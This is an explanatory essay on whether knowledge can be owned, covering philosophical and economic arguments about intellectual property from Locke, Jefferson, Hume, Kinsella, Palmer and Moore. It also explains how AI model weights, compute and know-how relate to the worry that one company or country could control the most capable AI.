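# Can knowledge be owned, and is AI capability in the hands of one company or country a danger?

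## What do "owning", "knowledge" and "AI capability" mean?

The central question about owning knowledge is whether anyone may rightly stop others from using a fact, proof, method or design that they could learn and use for themselves. The subject is an old one in law, philosophy and economics, and states have granted limited rights of this sort for centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property*, Venice set up the first lasting patent system in 1474, and scholars treat England's Statute of Anne of 1710 as the first modern copyright law.

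Control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a much newer subject. A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and people disagree about how dangerous it would be for one company or state to control the best of them. The two subjects overlap because an AI system is partly knowledge, which people can copy almost for free, unlike the chips, electricity and skilled staff it also requires.

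### Four things people call knowledge

Einstein's understanding of the theory of relativity was a state of one person's mind. The theory itself is a content, a set of claims about space, time and gravity that any physics student can also grasp. Einstein's papers are an expression of that content in particular words and equations. Einstein also had a skill at doing physics, a sense of which problems were worth the effort, that nobody acquires just by reading his papers.

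The philosopher Karl Popper separated the state of mind from the content more sharply than most. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) imagines two disasters. In one, all machines and tools disappear, along with everyone's memory of how to use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. Popper thought civilisation would get going again after much suffering. In the other, the libraries disappear too, and he expected no recovery for many millennia. The survivors are equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the books contain. Popper concluded that these contents form a "third world", distinct from physical objects and from minds. Opponents reply that books and theories are only expressions of people's mental states, and tools for producing similar states in others. We can discuss ownership without settling that dispute,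 since either side can accept that two people may learn the same theorem from different books.

Philosophers disagree about whether skill, or know-how, is knowledge of facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is true. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* shows why many philosophers have agreed with him. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. Some philosophers have since argued that know-how is knowledge of facts. Many of them add that a person must grasp those facts in a practical way, so on their view too the pupil needs practice in the water.

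That need for practice affects what it costs to pass knowledge on. The economist Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, contrasts a design for a new product with the ability to add. Anyone with a photocopier or a disk drive can copy the design for a tiny fraction of what it cost to create, whereas training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. The design also remains usable after its designer dies, unlike the skill, which is lost with the person.

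The dispute over owning knowledge is about whether anyone may own its content, such as a theory, a chemical process or the design of an engine, and forbid others to use it. Nobody seriously proposes to own another person's understanding, and a firm that wants someone's know-how has to hire that person or train somebody else. Owning an expression of knowledge is common, but it leaves the content free. An author can hold the copyright in a paper about relativity, while anyone else can explain the theory in their own words and hold the copyright in that explanation.

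### Ownership as a bundle of rights

In everyday speech, ownership is a relation between a person and a thing. Lawyers and philosophers more often describe it as a set of relations among people concerning that thing. If Bob owns a car, he is free to drive it, everyone else has a duty not to take or damage it, and he has the power to lend or sell it.

The best-known inventory of these relations comes from the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré, who in a 1961 essay called "Ownership" listed eleven "standard incidents", meaning the rights and burdens that normally come with owning something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets them out in plain terms. Six are rights over the thing:

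- to possess it, that is, to have exclusive physical control of it;
- to use it;
- to manage it, by deciding who else may use it and how;
- to take the income from it;
- to consume, waste or destroy it (Honoré's "right to the capital");
- to be secure against others who would take it away.

An owner can also transfer these entitlements, which have no fixed end date. Two incidents are burdens on the owner, who must not use the thing to harm others and may lose it to creditors. Under the last, which Honoré called residuary character, the thing returns to the owner when everyone else's rights in it end.

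Owners often split the bundle of rights. When a landlord lets a house, the tenant gets possession and use, while the landlord keeps the income and takes the house back when the lease ends. A bank with a mortgage on the same house may seize and sell it if the landlord stops paying. A neighbour may have a right of way across the garden. Owners can split rights over intangible things just as easily. American copyright law gives an author separate rights to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies, display it and perform it, and the author can sell each to a different buyer. A novelist may therefore sell the film rights and keep the right to publish the book.

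Some legal theorists think nothing holds the bundle of rights together, and a few have proposed dropping the word "ownership" from technical legal language. Others look for a core, which the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone found in one person's "sole and despotic dominion" over a thing, to the exclusion of everyone else. Most modern owners have far less control than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), theorists usually see the right to exclude as the key to ownership, although some give more weight to the owner's power to set the agenda for how people use the thing.

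For knowledge, the right to exclude others matters more than any other right of ownership. A car owner needs that right to be able to drive, because the owner can't use a car that someone else has taken. But a mathematician can keep using a theorem however many other people use it. Owning the theorem would let the mathematician forbid other people to use it or charge them for it, but would add almost nothing to what the mathematician can already do with it.

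Whether such a power counts as "property" depends partly on the definition. A narrow definition covers only what people can physically possess or occupy, which excludes patents and bank balances. Patents do qualify under a broader definition that covers any right one person can pass to another. Neither definition shows that the power to exclude is justified.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with the car, and non-rival if any number of people can use it without leaving less for one another, as with the theorem. Thomas Jefferson remarked on this feature of ideas in a letter of 1813. A good is excludable if its holder can in practice keep others from using it. The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations.

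| | Excludable: the holder can keep others out | Non-excludable: keeping others out is impossible or costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival: one use prevents another** | A computer chip | A parking space at a shopping centre |
| **Non-rival: many can use it at once** | A secret recipe | A published theorem |

Romer gives the example of a parking space. Only one car fits in it, but posting a guard at every space would cost more than the spaces are worth.

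In Romer's account, rivalry is a purely technological property of a good. Excludability depends on both technology and law, so it can change. A recipe locked in a safe is excludable, but it stops being so once a newspaper prints it. Software can become excludable when its maker encrypts it or a legislature forbids copying it. Some knowledge is nearly impossible to keep others from using. *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), the Nobel Prize's lay account of the work for which Romer shared that year's economics prize, gives the Pythagorean theorem as an example.

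Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, illustrates the lower left cell with a crime. Two former employees of the chemical company Du Pont demanded $10 million and threatened to reveal its secret process for making Lycra, a stretch fibre. If they had revealed it, Du Pont could still have made Lycra as before, but it would have lost its position as the only firm that knew how.

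A firm can also expand production without duplicating the non-rival goods it uses. In one of Romer's examples, a firm spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design.

Intellectual property is the body of law that makes some non-rival goods excludable, and four of its branches matter most. Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy, adapt and perform it once it exists in some fixed form. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right, generally for 20 years, to make, use and sell a new, useful and non-obvious invention, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. Trade secret law protects valuable business information against theft and other misappropriation for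 as long as the holder keeps it secret. A trademark is a sign, such as a name or logo, that shows customers which business a product comes from, and its owner can stop other businesses from using a confusingly similar one.

These rights cover content to very different degrees. A trademark has little to do with knowledge. Copyright protects only the expression. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (1994), a treaty that binds the organization's members, excludes ideas, methods of operation and mathematical concepts from copyright. A trade secret does cover content, but anyone who discovers the same thing independently may use it. Only a patent also binds independent inventors, and many countries refuse patents on scientific theories and mathematical methods, according to *What is intellectual property?* (2020), a booklet from WIPO,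 the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A published theorem therefore belongs in the lower right cell because of the law as well as its nature.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the input is text and the output is a prediction of what text should come next. The weights start as random values. A training program then compares the model's predictions with real text, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast quantity of writing. Further rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. The trained model's abilities depend on the final values of the weights, which are stored in a computer file. Developers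 call the most capable models at any given time "frontier models".

Compute means the chips and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Answering one question takes far less compute, but serving millions of users or running large teams of AI agents around the clock takes a great deal.

These ingredients fall into different cells of the table. The weights are non-rival because a thief who copied the file would leave the original in place, as the blackmailers would have left Du Pont its process. The weights are also excludable while the developer keeps them on guarded servers, whatever their legal classification, which is still unsettled. Electricity is rival, and so are chips, since a chip busy with one job is not free for another. The know-how of the engineers who prepare data and rescue failing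 training runs is also rival, for the reason Romer gave about the ability to add. AI capability, the power to get things done with AI, requires weights, compute and know-how together.

Most people use AI without holding any of the three. When someone types a question into a chatbot, it goes over the internet to a data centre, where the developer, or a cloud company working for it, runs the model on its own chips and sends back the answer but not the weights. The developer can set a price, record the conversation, refuse certain requests, replace the model overnight or close the account. In Honoré's terms, the user has limited permission to use the model, while the company keeps possession, management and income.

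An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A person who has the file and enough chips to run it can use the model without asking the developer, change its behaviour by further training, and keep it after the developer has gone out of business. The developer has no practical way to take it back. Having the file does not by itself give someone the full capability, because the largest open-weight models need more computing equipment than a household or small firm normally owns. An outsider with only online access to a model can still reproduce some of its abilities by collecting its outputs in bulk and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

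### Two separate questions

The first question, then, is whether anyone can own knowledge in the sense of content, and what would justify giving one party a right to exclude everyone else from it. The second is whether it is dangerous for one firm or state to control the most powerful AI. One danger people have in mind is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Another is domination as political philosophers use the word, which means living under someone else's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it.

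Whether knowledge can be owned does not settle whether concentrated AI capability is a danger, because a right to exclude others is different from the ability to exclude them. Even if every court and philosopher agreed that nobody can own knowledge, a company that held the best model weights, the chips to run them and the engineers to improve them could still turn people away, just as a cook can keep a recipe secret without help from the law. If knowledge can be owned, control might still be widely spread, since an owner may license everyone who asks, and a patent is published for anyone to read. Ownership rules affect how quickly rivals can catch up, but they do not provide the chips that rivals need.

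A moral view on whether knowledge can be owned doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether concentrated AI capability is dangerous. A person may think that inventors fully deserve their patents and still fear a single company controlling the strongest AI. Someone who thinks no one can own a theorem may still want very few people to hold the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen.

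## Is knowledge the kind of thing that can be owned?

Some critics of patents and copyright think knowledge is not the kind of thing anyone can own, however hard inventors work and however much society gains by rewarding them. Some of them argue that nobody can possess an abstract thing, others that property makes sense only where goods are scarce, and others that a right over an idea is really a right over other people.

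### Owning what nobody can hold

An abstract object has no place in space and no physical effects. Numbers are the standard example, and many philosophers add propositions, the claims that sentences express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument against intellectual property that starts from this idea. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can own a thing that nobody can possess.
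2. Nobody can possess an abstract object, because it has no physical contact with anything.
3. The content of knowledge, such as a theorem or a design, is an abstract object.

If all three premises are true, nobody can own the content of knowledge. Claiming to own the novel *A Tale of Two Cities*, rather than a printed copy of it, would make as little sense as claiming to own the number 2.

The usual reply is that the first premise is false. In the 2013 talk *Privacy, Intellectual Property, and Rights*, Narveson uses the example of a car thief, who possesses the car but does not own it. The owner keeps rights against other people even after losing physical control of the car. A defender of the argument could answer that a car is still something a person could physically possess. But creditors own debts and shareholders own shares, and nobody can physically possess either. If the right to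 exclude is the core of ownership, physical possession is unnecessary. A legislature can forbid everyone but one publisher to print a novel, and the ban applies to printers and their presses, which are physical.

Critics may still refuse to call such a power "property". Legislators could then grant it under another name, such as "intellectual content rights", the term the encyclopedia suggests.

Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian lawyer who wants to abolish patents and copyright, makes a more concrete version of the argument. Kinsella (2025) writes that information exists only as the arrangement of some physical thing, and that the owner of a thing doesn't separately own its features. Someone who owns a red car doesn't own the color red, because if they did, they would own every other red thing in the world.

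That is a good reason to deny that anyone could fully own a feature that many things share. But patents and copyrights give narrower rights. A company with a patent on a hinge can stop me from making that hinge in my shed, but it does not own the ones I make. Kinsella himself calls this power a "negative servitude", a veto over some uses of another person's property. Neighbours create such vetoes by agreement, as when one pays another never to build above a certain height. Kinsella objects that the people whom a patent restricts never agreed to it. That is an objection about liberty, and it assumes that the power is possible.

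### Property without scarcity

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked why anyone would divide up goods of which everybody already had more than enough. If someone seizes my share of an unlimited good, I need only stretch out my hand for more. Hume's examples were water and air. Faraci (2014), in *Do Property Rights Presuppose Scarcity?*, reconstructs the argument that later writers have drawn from this passage:

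1. Property rights are legitimate only insofar as they are necessary.
2. They are necessary only to avoid the injury that occurs when one person's use of a good wins out over another's.
3. Such injury can occur only if goods of that type are scarce.

Critics of intellectual property add that knowledge is non-rival and therefore not scarce. They conclude that property rights over it are illegitimate.

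Kinsella similarly argues that to do anything successfully, a person needs both resources and the knowledge of how to use them. Two bakers may fight over an oven, so they need a rule about who owns it, but they can both follow the same recipe without getting in each other's way. Palmer (1990), in *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?*, adds the economist Arnold Plant's point that property in land is a response to a scarcity that already exists, whereas a patent creates one.

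Faraci grants the first premise for the sake of argument, though one could resist it, because people may have good reason to adopt an institution they could manage without. He mainly disputes the assumption that property has only one purpose. If somebody takes a chair I made, some theories of property hold that this harms me even if identical chairs are plentiful, because I have a special connection with that one. The example supports intellectual property less well, since a person who copies my design leaves me with the design. But anyone who thinks that creators earn rights by their labour, or that exclusive rights encourage invention, has a reason for property that does not depend on scarcity.

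People can also come into conflict over things they could share. Stern (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*, begins with the musicians who objected when Donald Trump played their songs at campaign rallies in 2015 and 2016. R.E.M. could still sing the song Trump used, but the band didn't want it played at his rallies, much as a conservationist may want a piece of land left alone. Stern concludes that rivalry should include conflicts between people who want to use a thing and people who don't want them to.

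This greatly broadens the idea of rivalry. Faraci imagines Jill, a misanthrope who is hurt whenever other people have things they desire, and nobody thinks her distress should give her a say over their property. A mathematician who simply disliked other people using a theorem would have a similar complaint. The musicians' complaint seems weightier, because they did not want the public to associate them with a candidate. Stern accepts that telling the two complaints apart requires judging whose wishes deserve protection. We cannot make that judgement just from the fact that many people can use an idea at once.

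Others deny that knowledge is abundant. Himma (2005) argues in *Abundance, Rights, and Interests* that a resource is scarce when people want more of it than they can get. Living space is scarce in this sense, even though space may be infinite. Similarly, there are infinitely many truths, but people can use only those that somebody has worked out, and proving Fermat's Last Theorem took centuries. Gamrot (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Himma's Intellectual Property Theory*, objects that no human labour can make an abstract object more available. That may be correct about the theorem, which was presumably true all along, but someone who wanted a proof of it in 1900 could not get one.

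Himma's observation is about knowledge that nobody has found yet, but Hume was asking about goods that are already available. Once a proof is published, any number of people can read it without leaving less for others. The scarcity of discoveries is therefore a reason to support the people who look for them, but a further argument is needed to show that this support should include a right to exclude others from using what they find.

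An older reply comes from Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American abolitionist who wanted inventors to own their ideas for ever. He argued that if people may freely use whatever they can use without getting in each other's way, then a hammer should be free to different people at different times, and a road to as many people as it can carry. Palmer answers that two people may want the idle hammer tomorrow, even if nobody else wants it today. Spooner does show that most people accept property in idle things, but owning a hammer settles who may use it when two people want it at once, and no such conflict arises over a theorem.

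### Jefferson's candle

Opponents of intellectual property often quote *Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter the former American president wrote on 13 August 1813. Jefferson wrote that a person can keep an idea exclusively only by keeping it to himself. Once he tells it, everyone has it, and the hearers can't give it back even if they want to. The teller loses nothing, just as "he who lights his taper [thin candle] at mine, receives light without darkening me".

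Jefferson was arguing against people who thought that inventors had a natural right to their inventions, which their heirs could inherit. He doubted that anyone had a natural right even to an acre of land. He held that people own a thing by nature only while they occupy it, and that stable ownership is "the gift of social law". He thought it would be strange, then, for an idea to be natural property. Society may give inventors an exclusive right to the profits from their inventions, to encourage useful ideas, but he said it may also refuse, "without claim or complaint from anybody".

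In the letter, Jefferson therefore argues against a natural right to ideas but leaves patent law open as a matter of policy. Kinsella could not accept all of the letter, because he holds that the first person to take up unowned land owns it by right. Jefferson doubted that patents were good policy. He remarked that nations without them seemed to produce as many new devices as England, but he offered no figures.

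American judges have tended to err in the other direction. In *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966), the Supreme Court relied almost entirely on Jefferson to interpret the patent clause of the Constitution. It said he had written the Patent Act of 1793 and had come to see the social and economic case for patents. Walterscheid (1999), in *The Use and Abuse of History*, checked these claims against the records. Jefferson had drafted a patent bill, probably the one introduced in Congress in February 1791, but it did not pass. He did not write the 1793 Act, which included some of his proposals but left out many others. He was still sceptical of patents in 1815. He had invented a way to process hemp, and he planned to describe it anonymously in the newspapers so that no "interloping patentee" could stop people from using it.

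Jefferson's views thus had less effect on patent law than the Court supposed. That doesn't make his argument any better or worse, and someone who accepts the argument can still support or oppose patents.

### Must people share whatever they can share?

According to the scarcity argument, nobody needs property in knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out a more ambitious moral argument, that everybody has a claim to use it. According to this argument, if many people can use a work at the same time, they should have as much access to it as possible. Works protected by copyright, patents and trade secrets can be used in this way, so there is at least an initial case against letting anyone restrict access to them.

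The philosopher Adam Moore rejects the first step. His counterexamples, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, include private thoughts, personal financial records and information that bears on national security. A million people could read my diary without using it up, but this gives none of them even a weak claim to read it. The design of a weapon is just as easy to share, and that makes it more dangerous. For private information, non-rivalry strengthens the case for keeping people out, because a secret that has spread through a town can't be returned the way a stolen necklace can.

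A defender of open access could limit the claim to works that are already public and harm nobody. This would exclude the diary and the weapon but still cover most patents and nearly all published books. The narrower claim needs further support, since the ease of sharing wasn't enough in Moore's cases.

Himma thinks a right to information has to rest on people's interests. Non-rivalry is a feature of the information, and we can't infer from it how much anyone needs the information or what its creator may be entitled to. Himma finds it plausible that people have a moral right to vital information, such as how to earn a living in their society, because one person can learn it without depriving another. Most of what people read, watch and listen to is not vital, and he sees no comparable right to a pop song. A general right of access would also have odd results, such as letting someone go to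 court to make a songwriter disclose a song that nobody had yet heard.

Himma concedes that non-rivalry is a reason against intellectual property, though not a conclusive one. By his own test, that reason should be strongest for information such as the formula of a life-saving drug, which is both vital and easy to share. But drug makers are among the firms that care most about patents, so sorting information by how much people need it does not resolve the conflict.

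### Other people's hands

Palmer's main argument is that owning an idea restricts other people's liberty. The argument starts from the premise that people own their bodies and whatever they have justly acquired, and may use these as they like unless they interfere with someone else's body or goods. A right over an idea lets its holder stop them even when they haven't interfered with either. The owner of a dance could use force to stop other people from taking certain steps. The owner of a tune can forbid musicians to blow air through their own instruments in a certain sequence, which Palmer regards as control over the musicians themselves.

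The obvious reply is that all property restricts other people. If I own a car, nobody else may swing a bat into it, even if they own the bat. Palmer anticipates this by quoting an earlier book by Narveson, who wrote that owning an Apple Macintosh means having one at one's disposal and doesn't stop anyone else from having one too. In Palmer's own example, if I own an abacus, you may not take it, but you can build another from your own wood or count on your fingers. If I own the design of the abacus, however, you need my permission to build one.

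In his 2013 talk, Narveson himself made the reply that all rights restrict, this time against Kinsella. He said that owning his car gives him some control over what you may do with yours, since you may not crash into it. The two remarks are compatible. A right is not wrong merely because it restricts people, but a right over a design restricts far more of what other people do than a right over one object.

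Whether the wider restriction is unjust depends on what owning materials entitles people to do with them. Kinsella, whom Faraci quotes, holds that a patent gives an inventor control over everyone else's tangible property. In Faraci's example, I think of a new kind of wooden boat, and a patent would stop you from building it out of your own wood. If owning wood includes the freedom to make it into any shape, the patent takes something from you. A defender of patents will say that owning wood never included that freedom, just as it never included the freedom to build a dam that floods a neighbour's field. Narveson makes a similar point about copyright. Kinsella objects to force against "otherwise legitimate" uses of property, but the two sides disagree about whether printing someone else's book is legitimate, and owning the materials doesn't settle that.

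The liberty argument is also independent of scarcity. Faraci imagines a machine that makes hamburgers out of nothing, at no cost. If I owned the machine and its endless supply of hamburgers, you would have the same rights over your own kitchen as before. Kinsella and Palmer object to ownership of a pattern because it limits what everyone else may do in their own kitchens, and that objection would apply however scarce hamburgers were.

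Another defence of patents comes from Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, who argued that a patent does not deprive others of an object that would not exist without the inventor. This seems fair to a copier, who could not have built the object before the inventor thought of it, but much less fair to someone who would have thought of it anyway.

This last problem divided Spooner and the New York newspaper editor William Leggett, who both opposed slavery and defended private property. Leggett opposed patents and copyright, partly because nobody who claims an idea can be sure that someone else did not have it at the same moment. The novelist Ayn Rand, who defended patents, considered two inventors who work for years on the same device, one of whom reaches the patent office an hour before the other. She thought the loser had to accept defeat, as in any competition. But she also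 held that governments only recognise a right that inventors already have. As Palmer points out, it is hard to see how arriving an hour later at the patent office could destroy such a right.

Narveson generally supports intellectual property, but here he sides with the second inventor. Newton and Leibniz arrived at the calculus independently. By Narveson's dates, Newton had the essentials first, in 1666, but Leibniz published first, in 1684. Leibniz took nothing from Newton, so a right that barred him from using his own discovery would protect one thinker by attacking another. The liberty argument is therefore strongest against patents, which bind independent inventors. It is weaker against copyright, because two poets who independently wrote the same poem could each hold rights in their own work.

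### Four test cases

Nobody possesses the number 2, and nobody could keep other people from using it. A legislature could still create a legal power over it, perhaps by making everyone pay a fee to print the numeral, and "owning" the number could only mean holding that power. Such a law would be coherent but absurd, because it would restrict almost everything people do with quantities, and no work or benefit would justify it. In Narveson's view, a person does own the mind that thinks of the number.

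Someone who publishes a proof can own the copyright in its text, and honest readers will give them credit. Kinsella agrees that credit is due but treats it as a matter of honesty, separate from property. The author no longer has exclusive possession of the reasoning, since anyone who has followed the proof can use it. Spooner would have let the discoverer charge those users forever. Such a right is not contradictory, but present law generally doesn't grant it. The author can therefore own the wording in the full sense, but could own the content only through a right that legislators created.

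The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Ginger, who invents a recipe for spicy noodles and never writes it down. While she keeps it to herself, she has exclusive possession of it, the only kind of exclusive possession that Jefferson thought nature allows for an idea. Kinsella denies that this is ownership, because Ginger merely has the ability to keep others from knowing the recipe. The encyclopedia suggests that she has at least a minimal moral claim to control it, and that this claim helps explain why a customer who buys the recipe on condition of secrecy must keep his word.

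But Ginger's claim against being forced to talk can rest on her right over her own mind and body. She also doesn't need to own the recipe to bargain with Fred, since people pay cello teachers without supposing that the teachers own the techniques. If Fred breaks his promise and tells the whole street, Ginger can complain about Fred. In Palmer's view she has no claim against the neighbours, just as Coca-Cola could sue a chemist who dropped leaflets of its formula over New York, but not the people who picked them up and started brewing. Knowledge can then be "owned" only in the sense that someone has exclusive possession of it and a right not to be forced to disclose it.

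**A secret that two people found.** Two chemists who don't know each other discover the same process, and both keep it secret. Neither has exclusive possession of it, and neither can claim a right to exclude the other, since both did the same work. Spooner concluded that such an invention belongs to both. Leggett, writing about two people who happen to write the same book, asked what happens to one owner's right if the other gives the work to the public. Spooner might have answered that one co-owner of a house cannot give away the whole house. But then the first chemist would need a stranger's permission to publish what he had worked out alone. Each chemist remains free to use the process, keep it secret or publish it, but can have a right to exclude the other only by getting a patent.

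## What could justify exclusive rights over knowledge?

A right over a discovery limits what other people may do with their own hands and materials, so anyone who proposes one owes them a reason. Some philosophers answer that creators have a moral claim to what they make, which the law should recognise whether or not anyone else benefits. Others treat exclusive rights as a policy tool that a legislature may strengthen, shorten or abolish depending on the results. Someone can reject the first view without rejecting the second. For example, Franklin (2013), in *The Case Against a Moral Right to Intellectual Property*, denies that inventors have this moral claim but does not argue that states act wrongly in granting patents.

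### Labour

The English philosopher John Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that belonged to everybody in common. His answer, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), runs roughly as follows:

1. Each person owns his own body, and therefore his own labour.
2. Someone who works on a thing that nobody owns mixes his labour with it.
3. Nobody else can then take the thing without also taking the labour.
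4. The thing therefore belongs to the worker, as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for others and takes no more than he can use before it spoils.

Locke was writing about acorns, apples and farmland. His condition that people leave enough for others, known as the Lockean proviso, is easy to meet when someone drinks from a river, because plenty of water remains. It is harder to meet with land, since every fenced field leaves less. Knowledge at first seems more like the river. Recipes don't rot, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and someone who writes a poem and keeps it secret leaves everyone else free to write poems.

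The second step has attracted the most ridicule. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1983 that the idea of mixing labour with an object makes no sense, because labour is an action and actions can't be mixed with objects. Robert Nozick asked why mixing my labour with an object should gain me the object rather than lose me the labour. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, I lose the juice and don't come to own the sea. The French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon asked why the second person to work on a thing should not gain as good a title as the first. An engineer who spends ten years improving somebody else's patented engine might well ask the same.

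The third step is especially doubtful for knowledge, because knowledge is non-rival. If someone eats the acorns I spent the morning gathering, I lose the product of my work, but I can still use my recipe after someone else cooks from it.

In *Justifying Intellectual Property* (1989), the philosopher Edwin Hettinger considered whether inventors deserve ownership as a reward, and doubted it for two reasons. First, the market value of a new drug depends partly on chemistry that other people worked out, so the inventor's labour produced only some of that value. Second, even if hard work deserves a reward, that reward need not be a right to exclude others from using the invention. A surgeon who saves a patient's life deserves a fee and thanks, but we don't usually think she owns a share of the patient's later earnings.

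In *Saving Locke from Marx*, Mossoff (2012) defends Locke against Hettinger. Mossoff reads Locke's "labour" as any productive activity that sustains and improves human life, which clearly includes inventing a drug. On this reading, a defender of Locke need not calculate what fraction of the drug's price came from the inventor. Hettinger's point about rewards still stands, because a prize would also reward productive activity.

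### Worse off than when?

Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on mixing labor. He starts from the idea that creating something gives a person a weak claim that others should leave it alone, much as a student who writes a good paper has a claim to a good grade. He thinks that effort, desert or respect for people's freedom to run their own lives could each support such a claim. He then reads Locke's proviso as requiring that nobody else end up worse off than they were immediately before the creator took exclusive control. Moore concludes that if this condition is met, nobody has grounds to complain and the weak claim becomes a right.

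Economists call a change that helps someone and harms no one a Pareto improvement, and Moore thinks it unreasonable to object to one. A looser rule would let people enrich themselves by harming others. A stricter rule that required creators to benefit other people too would, in his view, force them to give free rides. Lambrecht (2015), in *On water drinkers and magical springs*, says such arguments change the question from "why intellectual property?" to "why not?", and disputes that copyright is always a Pareto improvement.

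Whether it does depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare people's present one. Waldron imagines a man dying of an incurable disease. A chemist discovers a cure in his own laboratory and gives it to his friends, but refuses it to the dying man because he dislikes his politics. Suppose we add to Waldron's story that the man has six years to live, and that another laboratory would have found the same cure in five years and sold it to anyone. If the chemist holds a patent that lasts more than six years, the answer differs under each of three baselines.

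| Baseline | Is the dying man worse off? |
|---|---|
| His condition just before the discovery | No. He had no cure then and has none now. |
| A world in which the chemist never lived | Not for five years. After that he is, because the other laboratory would have sold him the cure. |
| A world in which the cure exists and anyone may make it | Yes, from the first day. |

Nozick's view of patents resembles the second row. He suggested that a patent should expire at about the time somebody else would have made the discovery independently. By that standard, twenty years is far too long for an invention that three firms were about to make.

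Moore defends the first row and objects that the third would turn nearly every possession into a harm. Someone with heart disease would be better off with my healthy heart, and so would a man who throws his dinner into a vat of acid if he had one of my two dinners, yet I harm neither of them by keeping what I have. Waldron adds that the dying man suffers in a new way, because he had prepared for a calm death and now spends his last years in bitterness. Moore answers that a man whose lover leaves him may suffer just as much without anyone having wronged him.

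Moore's comparisons fit a chemist who only keeps his cure secret. A chemist with a patent can also stop a second chemist from making the cure out of his own materials and giving it to the dying man, whereas keeping my heart doesn't stop anyone from building an artificial one. Franklin rejects arguments from the proviso partly because every right to exclude takes away some liberty, and that loss needs a justification even when nobody is materially worse off.

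Moore also counts opportunities as part of a person's well-being, which creates a problem for his argument. In one of his examples, Fred and Ginger write nearly the same computer program at the same time, and Fred's distribution contract lets him saturate the market before Ginger can sell hers. Moore admits that this may be wrong under his rule, but replies that Ginger had a chance of profit only because a property system existed, and that the system as a whole may compensate her. But if lost chances count for Ginger, they should also count for the dying man, who had a chance of getting the rival laboratory's cure. The first baseline then gives much the same answer as the second.

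The date of the comparison can also matter. The copyright scholar Wendy Gordon imagines an inventor whose health-giving enzyme is added to the public water supply. Some people become unable to digest ordinary food without it, and the inventor then forbids anyone else to make it. Those people are no worse off than on the day before the ban, since they never knew how to make the enzyme, but they are worse off than before it reached their taps, because they are now starving. Moore agrees that the inventor has harmed them if they had no say, but is less sure if they knowingly accepted the risk.

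Moore claims only that his argument gives creators exclusive possession and use of a work; they must bargain for any further rights. In the noodle recipe example, Ginger's neighbours agree that she may earn an income from the recipe but refuse to defend that arrangement for ever. A society can make a similar bargain by offering inventors limited rights in return for disclosure. *Natural Intellectual Property Rights and the Public Domain* (Breakey, 2010) argues that no theory of natural rights justifies strong intellectual property. If the rights Moore defends get most of their strength from a bargain, the public needs to know what it receives in exchange. This raises the question of incentives, which Moore had hoped to avoid.

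### Earlier discoveries

Every discovery builds on earlier ones. According to the social-product argument, knowledge is therefore the work of thousands of people, most of them dead and unpaid, and no single contributor may claim exclusive rights to it. Some critics compare an inventor who claims such rights to a worker who lays the last brick in a public dam and then claims the dam. People have made the same complaint in disputes over AI models that companies train on other people's writing.

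Spooner replied that society had neither produced inventors' ideas nor bought them. He thought it would take "something more than assertion" to show that people acquire a title to an idea simply by learning it. Moore adds that it is unclear who "society" is, or how it could own anything without facing the same problem of first acquisition as an individual. He argues that if thousands of people freely give away their ideas, neither they nor their descendants can later charge whoever used them. Otherwise, someone who wasted ten years because of false information others had shared could claim damages from them. Moore also points out that most people have paid for their education, through fees or taxes. Finally, he thinks the argument would prove too much, because a student's essay also draws on shared culture, yet teachers still think she deserves her grade.

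These replies work well against the idea that society owns all knowledge and charges rent for it. They are weaker against Hettinger, who needs to claim only that an inventor's contribution is smaller than the value of the finished product. A student can deserve a high grade for an essay about Darwin without gaining the right to stop other students from writing about him. And if freely shared ideas come without conditions, an inventor who builds on them has no duty to pay, but he has no special claim over them either. He could own only what he added, which is often hard to separate from what he built on.

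### Personality

In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that people need property to be free. He thought a will that stays inside a person's head is not yet fully real. A person gives her will an outward form that others can recognise by taking hold of a thing and shaping it, so seizing the thing interferes with her freedom. Ideas and talents begin inside the person, but an author can put them into a book and sell it. Hegel thought the buyer owns the copy, while the author may keep the right to produce more. He also remarked that protecting scholars from theft helps the sciences, which is an argument about incentives.

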